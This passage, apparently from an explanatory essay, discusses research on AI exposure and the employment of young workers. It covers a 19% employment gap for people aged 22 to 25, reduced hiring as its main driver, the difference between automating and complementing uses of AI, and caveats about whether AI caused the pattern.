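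Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap, up from 15% a year earlier, is the headline figure in the Stanford group's August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared.

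Employers have opened the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. Base pay has hardly responded. In this respect the data resemble the ten-worker calculation, which holds wages fixed and lets employment adjust.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. This is surprising if AI mainly evens out differences in expertise, because novices should then benefit while veterans lose out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but worse at what people learn from years of practice. An assistant that helped trainees gain that experience would be valuable, but only if employers hired them first.

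For Humans&, the most encouraging finding is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits Peng's claim that the two kinds of AI have different effects. However, the classification comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, which labels conversations with Claude and is only loosely connected to what employers do. The occupations also differ in other ways, and people may automate more in jobs that were already easy to cut.

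The causes of the whole pattern are uncertain too. The gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. But the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the pattern. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, though, that studies with other data and methods have reached a range of results.

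So far, replacement has mostly meant jobs that employers didn't fill, if AI is the cause at all. Such losses are easy to miss. An insurer that hires four trainees instead of ten has dismissed nobody, and its adjusters could truthfully say that AI had made them better at their work. The six people it didn't hire may never learn that AI was a factor.
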